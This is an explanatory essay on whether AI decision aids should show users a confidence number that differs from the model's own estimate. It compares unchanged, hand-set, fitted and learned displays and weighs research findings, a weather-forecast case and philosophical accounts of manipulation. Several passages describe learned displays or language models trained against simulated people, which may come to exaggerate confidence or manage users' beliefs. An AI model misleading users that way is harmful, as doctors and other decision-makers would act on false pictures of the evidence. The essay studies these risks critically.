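# Fixed and learned ways of setting the confidence an AI decision aid displays

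## How a model's estimate becomes a confidence shown to a person

An AI decision aid is a program that gives a person a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. A doctor might use one to judge whether a patient would benefit from a treatment, and a bank to judge whether a borrower will repay. The aid usually also displays a confidence, which is a number or phrase for how likely the recommendation is to be right. The person uses this confidence to decide how much to rely on the aid.

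Suppose an AI decision aid reads chest scans for a hospital. On one scan, it recommends a diagnosis of pneumonia and estimates a 70% chance that the diagnosis is right. What confidence should it show the doctor?

If a model estimates a 70% probability that its prediction is true, the obvious choice seems to be to display 70%. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) call it conventional wisdom that the displayed confidence should be a good estimate of that probability. They also cite several empirical studies in which people had trouble using such numbers to decide when to trust a prediction. If doctors tend to misinterpret 70%, showing them a different number might lead to better decisions, and some researchers have built displays that change the model's estimate before showing it.

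A designer can use a fixed mapping from the model's estimate to the displayed number, or train a system against a model of how people respond and let it select what to convey. Training raises a worry about belief management, which means choosing what to convey for its effect on a person's beliefs rather than to report the estimate. The worry may also apply to fixed mappings, since they too display a number that differs from the estimate.

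### What the estimate means

A model's confidence estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. We can check the scan reader by collecting all the scans it put at 70% and counting how many of those diagnoses were right. If it is calibrated, about 70 in every hundred should be.

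Models are not calibrated by default. Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were overconfident. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) says that rewarding current language models for correct answers during training does not calibrate them, so developers have to train for calibration separately.

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

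ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|

Say the program has read 400 scans. It gave 100 of them a confidence of 70%, and 60 of those diagnoses were right, a gap of 0.10. It gave the other 300 a confidence of 90%, and 270 were right, so the gap is zero. The ECE is 100/400 × 0.10, or 0.025.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidences aren't useful. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that a model would have an ECE of zero if it gave every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy, but its user couldn't tell from those confidences which answers to doubt.

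Calculations for confidence displays often use log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). At 50% it is 0, at 70% about 0.85, at 90% about 2.2 and at 99% about 4.6. The scale spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points make a large difference to the odds. Because the scale has no upper or lower limit, multiplying a log-odds value or adding to it always gives a number that converts back to a valid probability.

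Platt scaling, a standard calibration method that Guo and colleagues review, takes the network's raw score, multiplies it by one number, adds another, and converts the result to a probability. Engineers pick the two numbers so that the probabilities fit what happened in a set of held-out cases. The procedure uses no input from the doctor who will see the probability, and it doesn't depend on how she will read it.

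### What the person does with it

The displayed confidence is what the user sees, and it may differ from the model's estimate. If the estimates were perfectly calibrated but a hospital's software displayed every 70% as 80%, the displayed confidence would be ten points too high in those cases.

Anyone who wants to choose the change sensibly needs a human-response model, a prediction of how a person's belief or decision moves when a given confidence appears. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, use a straight line on the log-odds scale:

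log-odds of belief = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

Here "belief" is the person's own probability that the AI is right, b is general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly belief depends on the displayed number. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 believes exactly the number displayed. Li and Steyvers estimated average starting values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69 for people who had not yet seen how the AI performed. With these values, a person reads a displayed 50% as about 65%, and the doctor who sees the scan reader's 70% believes about 77%. For her to believe 70%, the screen would have to show 59%.

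Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, leads to very different advice. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) correct for this distortion in the reported number. If people perceive a reported 90% as 80%, an aid with an estimate of 80% should report 90%. Their formula, with a constant taken from an earlier survey of Americans, turns the scan reader's 70% into about 85%.

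For the same scan, the display would show the doctor 59% under one published response model and 85% under another. The models describe different tasks (guessing whether an AI is right, and weighing possible gains and losses), which may explain some of the difference. In Li and Steyvers's estimates, the standard deviation of w was 1.8, well over twice its mean, so few actual readers may resemble the average one. If a display adjusts its numbers for how people interpret them, any error in the model of that interpretation also affects the numbers shown.

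Some response models predict a person's decision without modelling their belief. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) estimates how likely an expert is to accept a recommendation that contradicts their first judgement, given the expert's confidence and the model's. The aid can then withhold the advice. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler model, in which a person accepts the recommendation when the displayed confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise does the task alone. The threshold is a − λ/(1 + β), where a is the person's own accuracy, λ is the effort of doing the task and β is the penalty for a mistake, on a scale where a correct decision earns 1. For a doctor who is always right but spends half a unit of effort on each scan, with a penalty of 1, the threshold is 75%. She would read our 70% scan herself, but if the screen showed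 76%, she would accept the diagnosis without looking at the scan.

### How to score the result

Designers who alter the estimate before displaying it usually want to improve how well the person and the aid perform together. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions the person gets right when using the aid. If a doctor alone gets 75 scans in 100 right, the program alone 80, and the doctor using the program 84, team accuracy is 84%. Bansal and colleagues optimise a broader measure, team utility, which also includes penalties for the person's effort and for mistakes.

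A scoring rule scores a probability forecast against what happened. It is proper if no other report scores better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse on average.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. When the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 90% scores −0.76, because the log score heavily penalizes the 90% forecast in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

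The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, and lower scores are better. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) turns it into a training reward for a language model that states a confidence p. The model receives 2p − p² when its answer is correct and −p² when it is wrong. If the true chance of a correct answer is q, the average reward is 2qp − p², which equals q² − (p − q)². This average is highest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. When q is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while reporting 90% gives 0.45.

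Team accuracy includes no such penalty. The doctor with the 75% threshold makes the same decision whether the display shows 76% or 99%, so team accuracy is the same, though the two displays would leave her with very different beliefs about the patient.

### Five designs

The designs that follow run from the least freedom to choose the display to the most.

The aid can show the estimate unchanged. All the work then goes into making the estimate good.

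A designer can use a hand-set mapping, which is a fixed rule chosen by judgement, such as showing everything between 60% and 80% as "likely". This approach is common enough to appear in ordinary guidance. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to translate confidence values into concepts people already understand, and to consider categories in place of a bare number. The prospect-theory formula of Nizri and colleagues is a borderline case. Its constant comes from data about people, but those people were not using the aid, and Nizri and colleagues did not tune the constant to improve anyone's decisions.

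With a fitted mapping, the designer chooses the form of the rule, and an optimiser uses a human-response model to find the best values for its few parameters. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, fitted two parameters, a stretch and a shift on the log-odds scale. The formula is nearly that of Platt scaling, but the target is what a simulated person decides after seeing the displayed confidence, rather than what happened in the cases.

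A learned policy can output numbers while using all the information in a case. Bansal and colleagues train the classifier for team utility, using their threshold rule in place of the person. The classifier takes all the features of a case as input, and there is no separate, unadjusted estimate to compare with the displayed one. *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) had earlier used a model of human decisions in training to choose how to present a problem, rather than what confidence to attach to a prediction.

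Finally, developers can train a language model end to end to put its own confidence into words. Band and colleagues used a reward based on a simulated reader's forecasts. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simulated listener who accepts or rejects the answer. Such a model can write "I estimate a 60% chance" or "I am fairly sure", or name two alternative diagnoses, and it also writes the surrounding sentences.

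| Design | Inputs | Who or what picks the output | Adjustable quantities | When adjustment stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate unchanged | The estimate | No one alters it | None in the display | Before use, once the estimate is calibrated |
| Hand-set mapping | The estimate | The designer | None fitted to users; a few values set by hand | Before use, when the designer settles the rule |
| Fitted mapping | The estimate | The designer picks the form, an optimiser the values | Two in Vodrahalli and colleagues | Before use, when fitting ends, unless someone refits it |
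| Learned policy that outputs numbers | All features of the case, up to 714 in Bansal and colleagues | A trained network, case by case | About 36,000 in their larger network on that 714-feature data | When training ends, unless the operator resumes it |
| Language model that words its confidence | The user's request and the text so far | The trained model, word by word | About 7 billion in Band and colleagues | When training ends, unless the operator resumes it |

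Some proposals fit neither the fixed nor the learned category. Imagine 100 scans that the program gives a 70% chance of showing pneumonia. The doctor already suspects pneumonia in 50 of the patients, and 45 of them have it. She doubts it in the other 50, and 25 of them have it. The program is calibrated, since 70 of the 100 patients have pneumonia, but the correct figure is 90% for the first group and 50% for the second. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that mismatches of this general kind can keep a sensible decision-maker from ever reaching the best policy, and they propose confidence values that also take the person's own confidence as an input. Their method uses more information than a fixed mapping can, but its target is still the patient's true condition, and it isn't trained on how the doctor responds to the display. Learned displays often use more inputs and also learn to influence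 people, but a method can do the first without the second.

### Why the contrast is hard to draw

The fitted mapping is the hardest to classify as fixed or learned. In use it is as fixed as a conversion table, since the same estimate always gives the same displayed number. But its two parameters came from an optimisation that searched for the display that would move a simulated person towards better decisions. An objection to systems that adapt their message to each case therefore barely applies to this mapping, but an objection to optimising messages against a model of people's responses still does.

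The last column of the table makes the distinction between fixed and learned designs even less clear. In the published examples, the learned systems stop changing when training ends, just as the fitted mapping stops changing when fitting ends. All five designs are therefore fixed in the sense that they are no longer being adjusted.

There are four main answers to the question of where the worry about belief management belongs:

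- It belongs only to learned displays, because a fixed mapping is a design choice like any other, which people can write down, inspect and answer for.
- It belongs to both, because a doctor who reads 85% when the estimate is 70% has a false picture of the evidence however the number came about, and whoever chose it is responsible.
- It depends on the reward, because a strictly proper score on what the reader ends up believing leaves nothing to gain from distorting that belief, while a reward for the reader's decision or agreement may leave a good deal.
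- It depends on which messages the designer allows, because a display limited to statements that are true on average cannot systematically mislead, whatever procedure chooses among them.

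## The case for treating a fixed mapping as an ordinary design choice

Anyone who designs a display has to decide how many decimals to print, whether to use percentages or words, and what colour to put behind them. On one view, a fixed mapping is another decision of this kind. A hospital that displays 86% whenever the estimate is 70% may have chosen badly, but it chose once, before any patient arrived, and the software does not adapt the number to the doctor. On this view, belief management is a concern only for learned displays.

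Vodrahalli and colleagues come close to this argument when they suggest viewing their own fitted mapping as a nudge. People are poor at intuitive probability, so a user may not grasp what an AI's reported confidence of 0.7 means, and a changed number could help. On this reading, the mapping is a translation, and displaying 86% is how to convey 70% to a doctor who underreacts to percentages.

### What the definition guarantees and what the designer has to add

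A fixed mapping takes only the aid's estimate as input, so the confidence a doctor sees doesn't depend on her name, her record of accepting advice or her first opinion of the scan. The mapping therefore can't treat doctors who are easy to persuade differently from those who aren't. This follows from the definition, so it is true of every fixed mapping, whether secret or published, set by hand or fitted to data.

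People can also check the whole of a fixed mapping in advance. If the aid recommends the likelier of two answers and rounds to whole percentages, its estimates run from 50% to 100%, and the mapping fits in a table of 51 rows. A hospital's safety committee could read every row before the first scan, which it couldn't do for a language model that words its own confidence.

A mapping keeps cases in order if the displayed number always rises with the estimate. A doctor who wants to double-check the least certain diagnoses first will then pick the same scans from the displayed numbers as she would from the estimates. But a rule that shows everything from 60% to 80% as "likely" hides the order within that range, and a badly designed table could even reverse two cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues considered only mappings that preserve the order.

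A mapping that gives every estimate a different displayed number is also invertible, so someone who knows it can work back from the display to the estimate. If the hospital keeps the formula secret, the doctor would have to record displayed numbers and diagnoses for months to find out what 86% means. A fixed mapping also has an author, or at least someone who approved it, but patients and doctors can hold that person to account only if the hospital discloses that the numbers are altered and who decided to alter them.

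### A mapping worked through

In Vodrahalli and colleagues' mapping, α is the stretch and β is the shift, and neither can be negative. For the answer that the AI recommends, the formula is:

log-odds of displayed confidence = α × log-odds of estimate + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the estimate unchanged. A larger α makes the displayed confidence rise faster with the estimate, and β sets the minimum displayed confidence. The full formula is symmetric in the two possible answers, so the display never shows higher confidence in the answer that the AI considers less likely.

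Take α = 1 and β = 1, which are illustrative values and not the fitted ones:

| Estimate | Log-odds of estimate | After adding 1 | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.41 | 80% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.85 | 86% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.39 | 92% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.94 | 98% |

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72. An estimate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 4.1 to 1, or 80%.

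Subtracting β from the log-odds of the displayed number and then dividing by α inverts the mapping. In this example, that means dividing the displayed odds by 2.72. A displayed 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become about 1.47 to 1, or 60%. A displayed 92% comes back as 81%, because the display had rounded the number. Rounding matters more near the top of the scale. A displayed 99% could come from any estimate between about 96.0% and 98.7%, and a mistake is about three times as likely at the lower end of that range as at the upper end.

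The example also shows how far a doctor would underestimate the aid's errors if she took the display at face value. In every 100 diagnoses displayed at 80%, she will expect 20 mistakes, but there will be about 40 if the estimates are calibrated. In every 100 displayed at 98%, she will expect 2 and there will be about 5. An estimate barely above 50% appears as 73%, so she never sees a number close to 50%. In percentage points, the exaggeration is greatest for the weakest recommendations. If the aid's estimates are lower for some kinds of patients, perhaps because it trained on few of them, their doctors will see the most inflated numbers, even though the mapping uses no information about the patients themselves.

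### How Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted and tested theirs

The experiments used four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants judged which art period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and what income level a person had, given census details such as age and education. They answered by moving a marker along a scale that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. They then saw the AI's advice on the same scale and could move the marker again.

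Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the advice as roughly 80% accurate. It was right on 90% of the paintings, 87% of the cities and 78% of the questions in each of the other two tasks. People on their own got between 64% and 73% right.

The human-response model is based on 7,871 responses collected from 246 Americans. After about half of the pieces of advice, people left the marker roughly where it was, so the model has two stages, each a small neural network. Both networks take the same twelve inputs, including the person's first answer, the advice, and facts such as age, sex and education. The activation network predicts whether the person will move the marker at all, and the integration network predicts how far.

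Both networks did reasonably well on data held back from training. The activation network was given pairs of cases, one in which the person moved the marker and one in which they didn't, and it gave the higher probability to the case with the move more than 80% of the time. The integration network accounted for 73% of the variance in how far people moved the marker.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then froze both networks and searched for the α and β that gave the lowest expected loss across their data. For each case, the expected loss is:

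(1 − a) × loss of the first answer + a × loss of the predicted new answer

Here a is the activation network's probability that the person moves the marker after seeing the displayed confidence. The loss is the negative log score of the simulated person's confidence. The search used each participant's age and education to simulate their response, but the finished mapping takes only the estimate as input.

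Vodrahalli and colleagues don't print the fitted values of α and β, even in the appendix. They report that β was large, which makes the displayed confidence jump as soon as the estimate passes 50%. They think this suggests that advice doesn't help people unless it is shown with enough confidence to make them reconsider.

In simulation, the altered display raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when the advice was right 79% of the time. When Vodrahalli and colleagues refitted the mapping to less and more accurate versions of the advice, the gain was 0.7 points at 75% accuracy and 3.1 points at 85%.

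For the first trial with people, the researchers recruited 50 Americans per task and randomly gave each one either the original or the altered advice. The altered advice led to larger gains in accuracy and confidence on nearly all the tasks. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from the university's AI institute, reports that accuracy improved by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. As the simulation had predicted, people gained most on the paintings and cities, where the advice was best.

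Vodrahalli and colleagues then tested the mapping on people in the UK without refitting it, again with 50 participants per task. Accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the altered advice on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities, or 5.2 points overall. When they pooled the American and British data, the differences in accuracy (p = 0.009) and confidence (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹) were both statistically significant. The British trial covered only paintings and cities, so about two-thirds of the people in the pooled data did one of the two tasks with the most accurate advice. The pooled result is therefore weaker evidence about the sarcasm and income tasks.

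The tiny p-value makes the gain in confidence look more impressive than it is. The measure runs from 0 for "unsure" to 1 for "certain", counts as negative when the answer is wrong, and isn't a proper scoring rule. Someone who is right 80% of the time and reports exactly 80% confidence, which is 0.6 on this scale, scores an average of 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.36. If they report 92.5% confidence with the same accuracy, their average rises to 0.51. That increase of 0.15 is as large as the whole British gain, and it comes entirely from overconfidence.

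### Is the mapping a translation?

If the altered number helps because it conveys the estimate better, a display that conveys nothing about the estimate should help less. In a smaller experiment that bears on this, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave 100 Americans the painting task and randomly assigned each to one of four displays. Two were flat, showing the same confidence for every recommendation. One showed it halfway between "unsure" and "certain", and the other 95% of the way to "certain".

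| Display | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain, adjusted for first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate unchanged | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Fitted mapping | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Flat, halfway | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Flat, near certain | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The adjusted gain compares people who started from similar answers, to allow for differences between the groups. On that measure, the near-certain flat display did as well as the fitted mapping, although people couldn't use it to tell a strong recommendation from a weak one. Vodrahalli and colleagues still prefer the fitted mapping because it led more people to revise their answers.

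With only 23 to 28 people per group, small differences mean little, but the result casts some doubt on the idea of translation. In this task, most of the benefit may have come from pushing people, who were right on about two-thirds of the paintings, towards an aid that was right on 90%. A flat display is also a fixed mapping, but it doesn't preserve order and can't be inverted. If team accuracy is the only goal, an experiment like this one gives a designer no reason to keep those properties, so someone would have to impose them as requirements.

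### Limits of the evidence

In most of these tests the aid was much better than the people using it, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Stanford HAI's article explains the improvement the same way. Exaggerating the aid's confidence could make a specialist who is better than the aid less accurate, and Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts such as doctors.

Their participants also weren't told after each question whether the AI had been right, so they had little chance to learn that its confidence was inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues had fitted their model of human responses to people who saw unaltered advice, then used it to predict reactions to altered advice, assuming that people would keep treating the numbers in the same way. That assumption may fail if users find out how the mapping works and start to undo it.

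Vodrahalli and colleagues say that it's unclear how reliable the method would be in practice and that it needs an accurate model of human behaviour. In the published abstract, they call the work "an initial exploration". James Zou, the senior author, acknowledged in Stanford HAI's article that an overconfident AI could persuade people to change a right answer to a wrong one. He added that such errors are inevitable, because the final decision belongs to a fallible human. Some errors are inevitable, but the display affects which ones people make and how often. Zou's reply is also hard to reconcile with the view that a fixed mapping is an ordinary design choice, which depends on a designer who accepts responsibility for the mapping's effects.

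Later research hasn't settled whether exaggeration is the right correction. No independent team seems to have repeated the four-task trial. The response models of Nizri and colleagues and of Li and Steyvers imply opposite corrections to a 70% estimate, and Vodrahalli and colleagues' own theory allows for both. If people either keep their first answer or adopt the advice exactly, the best display is sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident, depending on the person's first answer and how they weigh advice. A fixed mapping has no access to the person's answer, so it can neither correct for an individual's particular mistakes nor exploit that individual.

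### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

Weather forecasting is an older example, in which millions of people used displayed probabilities that differed from the true chance of rain. Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008) compared 169,163 forecasts from the channel's website with the rain recorded near 42 American locations over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, and rain fell in 18.0% of cases. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate enough to take at face value.

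The journalist Nate Silver described the exaggeration as deliberate. In a passage from his 2012 book, quoted by Econlib, he explains that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told him that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) reproduces a magazine article by Silver that makes the same claim and identifies Rose as a former vice president of the channel.

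Bickel and Kim, who also relied on Rose for their account of how the channel made its forecasts, tentatively suggest a different explanation for the low numbers, which is that the forecasters' software caused the bias. The forecasters didn't edit the probabilities directly. They changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", and a program then adjusted the underlying weather values to match. The program counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast and seemed to treat all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. The two explanations could both be partly true, but if the software caused the bias, perhaps nobody ever decided that a 5% chance of rain should appear as 20%.

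A larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), found that the overall bias had gone. It examined almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010, about a third of them from The Weather Channel. The Weather Channel's forecasts now averaged about one percentage point too low, although its next-day forecasts were still 3.2 points too high in the cooler half of the year. The study didn't include same-day forecasts, so it can't be used to tell whether the 5.5% had changed. In regional tables that combine forecasts from one to nine days ahead, rain followed a 20% forecast 14% to 18% of the time, with the lowest rate in *TWC East North Central* and the highest in *TWC Central*.

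Higher forecasts also didn't always mean more frequent rain. Bickel and colleagues found that it rained after 84% of the 70% forecasts, more often than after next-day forecasts of 80%. In the *TWC Southeast* table, it rained 66% of the time after a forecast of 50% but 48% of the time after a forecast of 60%. The channel combined computer models with human editing, so its forecasts weren't strictly a fixed mapping, but they show that stable, human-made rules don't guarantee that a higher displayed number means a likelier event.

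The case somewhat supports the view that altered probabilities are an ordinary design matter. The bias was regular enough for outsiders to measure, and users could learn from Bickel and Kim's results which forecasts needed adjusting. But the channel didn't archive its forecasts, so the researchers had to record them every day for over a year, and they could still only guess at the cause of the bias.

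Bickel and colleagues also found that the channel's avoidance of 50% made its forecasts worse. They report that the channel avoided 50% intentionally, because it believed people would take it to mean that the forecaster didn't know. But rain fell in only about 22% of the periods they studied, so a forecast of 50% means that rain is much more likely than usual.

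## The case that a misleading number misleads whoever chose it

Imagine two hospitals that use the same AI program to read scans. At each, the program estimates a 70% chance of pneumonia, but the doctor's screen shows 86%. The first hospital's software took the 86% from a table that a committee approved last year. At the second, a network trained on simulated doctors set it for this scan. Both doctors expect diagnoses like this one to be wrong about 14 times in 100, but the true figure is about 30.

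If the second doctor has a complaint, the first seems to have one too. She wanted to know how likely the diagnosis was to be right, and the screen showed her the wrong probability. The error may be easier to find and correct in a fixed table, but that doesn't make the number less misleading. A butcher whose scale adds 50 grams to every order is cheating his customers, even though he treats them all alike and an inspector could measure the error in a minute.

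People who object to an altered number might mean that it is false, that someone chose it to change a belief, or that it works by bypassing the doctor's reasoning. One of these objections can apply to a display even if the others don't.

### Is the number false?

Whether a displayed number is false depends on what readers take it to mean. The usual convention is that it gives the chance that the diagnosis is right. Under that convention, if the estimates are calibrated, a fixed mapping is false wherever its table displays a number different from the estimate, and anyone with the table can calculate the difference. Someone checking a learned policy has to collect its messages and count how often the diagnoses were right. The policy may be accurate, since training does not force a system to distort.

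An aid with badly calibrated estimates can display false numbers without deception, as a faulty thermometer does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find broad agreement that deceivers intend to cause beliefs they think are false. The committee knew that its table would turn 70% into 86%, so this looks like a clear case of deception.

But the same definition gives the committee its best defence, because it concerns what doctors believe rather than the number they see. If the true chance is 70% and doctors read 86% as roughly 70%, the hospital has displayed a false number to give them a true belief. A doctor shown 86% would put the chance at a little over 70% under the prospect-theory formula of Nizri and colleagues, but at 87% under Li and Steyvers's average values. The same display would therefore correct one reader and mislead another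 by 17 points. The committee can use this defence only if it considered what doctors would come to believe, and not if it picked the table because more diagnoses came out right.

### Did someone choose it to change a belief?

An unaltered 70% also changes what the doctor believes, as intended. The complaint therefore has to be about belief management in particular, such as displaying 86% because doctors tend to ignore 70%, and not about changes like rounding to whole percentages.

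The case for fixed mappings started from the fact that every designer has to choose some display. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to steer people towards better choices without forcing them, make a similar argument. They note that a surgeon describing an operation has to give either its survival rate or its death rate first, and they ask why it would be manipulative to choose deliberately.

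*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, gives a counterexample. Passengers on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into each other. But a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, having to choose how many decimals to show doesn't justify a designer in choosing the displayed number for its influence on the reader. The altered display is also harder to defend than the surgeon's choice, because 90% survival and 10% mortality are the same fact, while 70% and 86% are not.

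A learned policy may display a message that nobody chose. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, argue that an AI able to model a person's mind could manipulate them for some greater good without malice, even when the two are cooperating. They add that existing algorithms can optimise for such behaviour, so it needn't come from a badly specified goal. The developers still chose what to reward and decided to release the result. Both hospitals may therefore have managed their doctors' beliefs, but only the first has a committee that picked the 86%.

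### Does it go around the doctor's reasoning?

Noggle sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, doesn't fit a confidence display, because the doctor faces no penalty for ignoring a number. Bypassing reason, taken literally, doesn't fit either, because the doctor sees the 86% and thinks about it, whereas a subliminal message might work without any thought from its target.

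Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as hidden influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A secret mapping meets this definition, since the doctor knows about the number but not about the adjustment. Noggle objects that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative without being hidden, so a display that doesn't hide its influence could still be manipulative under another definition.

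Accounts of manipulation as trickery fit better. On these accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or reason. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons and turns it against her, which describes the first doctor well. She reads 86%, decides that 14 mistakes in 100 is an acceptable risk, and goes on to the next scan. Her reasoning is sound, but because the number is misleading, she is more likely to go wrong the more closely she follows it.

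If she normally misreads percentages and the mapping corrects for this, it is less clear whether the mapping manipulates her. Jason Hanna, another philosopher, suggests that manipulation uses non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. A correction that leaves her with the right belief improves her deliberation, so on his account it wouldn't be manipulation. None of these tests depends on whether a table or a network produced the number, although a language model that writes whole sentences can also mislead by mentioning some doubts and omitting others.

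### Deception for the user's own good

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, argue that researchers have concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and ignored deception's positive uses. They call deception benevolent when it aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. A progress bar that moves smoothly while the work behind it proceeds unevenly might be a mild example. An exaggerated confidence score that helps a doctor make fewer mistakes also seems to qualify.

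Using this label means admitting that the display deceives and defending it by its results. Vodrahalli and colleagues also admit that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user, and they say they aren't proposing the method for practical use. A company that sells diagnostic software gains when its product looks confident, so someone with no stake in sales needs to check the company's belief that exaggeration helps doctors.

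Noggle notes that few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. A common view is that it is wrong "pro tanto", meaning there is always a moral reason against it, which the benefits sometimes outweigh. If so, a hospital has a reason to look for an honest method first. It could teach doctors how often the aid is right at each level of confidence, or show 70% as "7 in 10 scans like this one". If either method worked as well as altering the number, the hospital would have no excuse for altering it.

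### Four dimensions of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues break manipulation by AI systems into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. They discuss several definitions of harm, including one on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it.

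This framework was designed for systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A fixed mapping doesn't plan anything, so applying the framework means asking some of its questions about the mapping's designer.

| Dimension | Fixed mapping | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | A hand-set mapping has no training reward, though its designer may profit from trusting users. Fitting selects values for their predicted effect on people. | If the reward depends on a human-response model, training favours messages for their effect on a simulated person. |
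| Intent | The designer's. Minutes, emails and the fitting code can show it. | Investigators would have to work out what the network predicts and what it pursues. |
| Covertness | High if the table is secret. Publishing it could remove most of this. | Usually high. Even the developers may not know why a message works. |
| Harm | Compare decisions made with the altered and the unaltered number. | The same comparison, but some designs have no unaltered number to compare with. |

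The two differ most in intent. Carroll and colleagues describe Ashton's definition, inspired by criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Investigators could check each condition for the committee. The committee could have shown 70%, it can see what doctors decide, it expected 86% to change those decisions, and it wanted them to change. It's much harder to say what a trained network foresees, because any model it has of the world is implicit in its weights.

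A behavioural test may be more practical. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system's influence on a person looks planned if the system adapts in ways that keep or increase that influence. Developers could retrain the network on simulated doctors who react differently and check whether its messages change in ways that produce the same decisions. This would be decent evidence, but it would take a research project, while reading the committee's minutes may settle the matter in an afternoon.

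Deliberate deception is therefore easier to prove against the developers of a fixed mapping than against those of a learned policy. But the developers of a learned policy may still be at fault. Noggle describes an argument by the philosopher Marcia Baron that a person can manipulate recklessly, by aiming to get someone to do something without caring enough about the means. A company that rewards a network for changing simulated doctors' decisions, and releases it without checking what it displays to doctors, could fit this description.

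Average results can hide harm with either design. If an altered display raises the number of correct diagnoses from 84 to 86 in 100, it may have prevented five mistakes and caused three. The hospital can call this a success even though those three patients would have been better off with the original number.

### Could the hospital redefine the scale?

The main reply to all these complaints is that the hospital could change what the number means. Suppose it renames the display "advice strength", removes the percentage sign, and publishes a table in which a strength of 86 corresponds to an estimated chance of 70%. The number is then no longer a false probability, just as a hurricane's category number isn't a false wind speed.

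Carroll and colleagues draw distinctions that support this reply. They count an influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and as coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't assent. Disclosure would therefore have to give the doctor a real choice as well as information, for example by letting her switch to the unaltered estimate.

A notice in the manual wouldn't be enough, because doctors have spent their careers reading numbers near 100 as near-certainty and would have to override that habit while reading scans, even when tired. The hospital could test whether the redefinition has worked by asking doctors how many of 100 diagnoses shown at 86 will be right. An answer of about 70 would mean it has, while an answer of 86 would mean the number still misleads them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a similar test to conversations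 with a manipulative chatbot. To judge an interface that discloses manipulation, it measures how much users' beliefs still shift.

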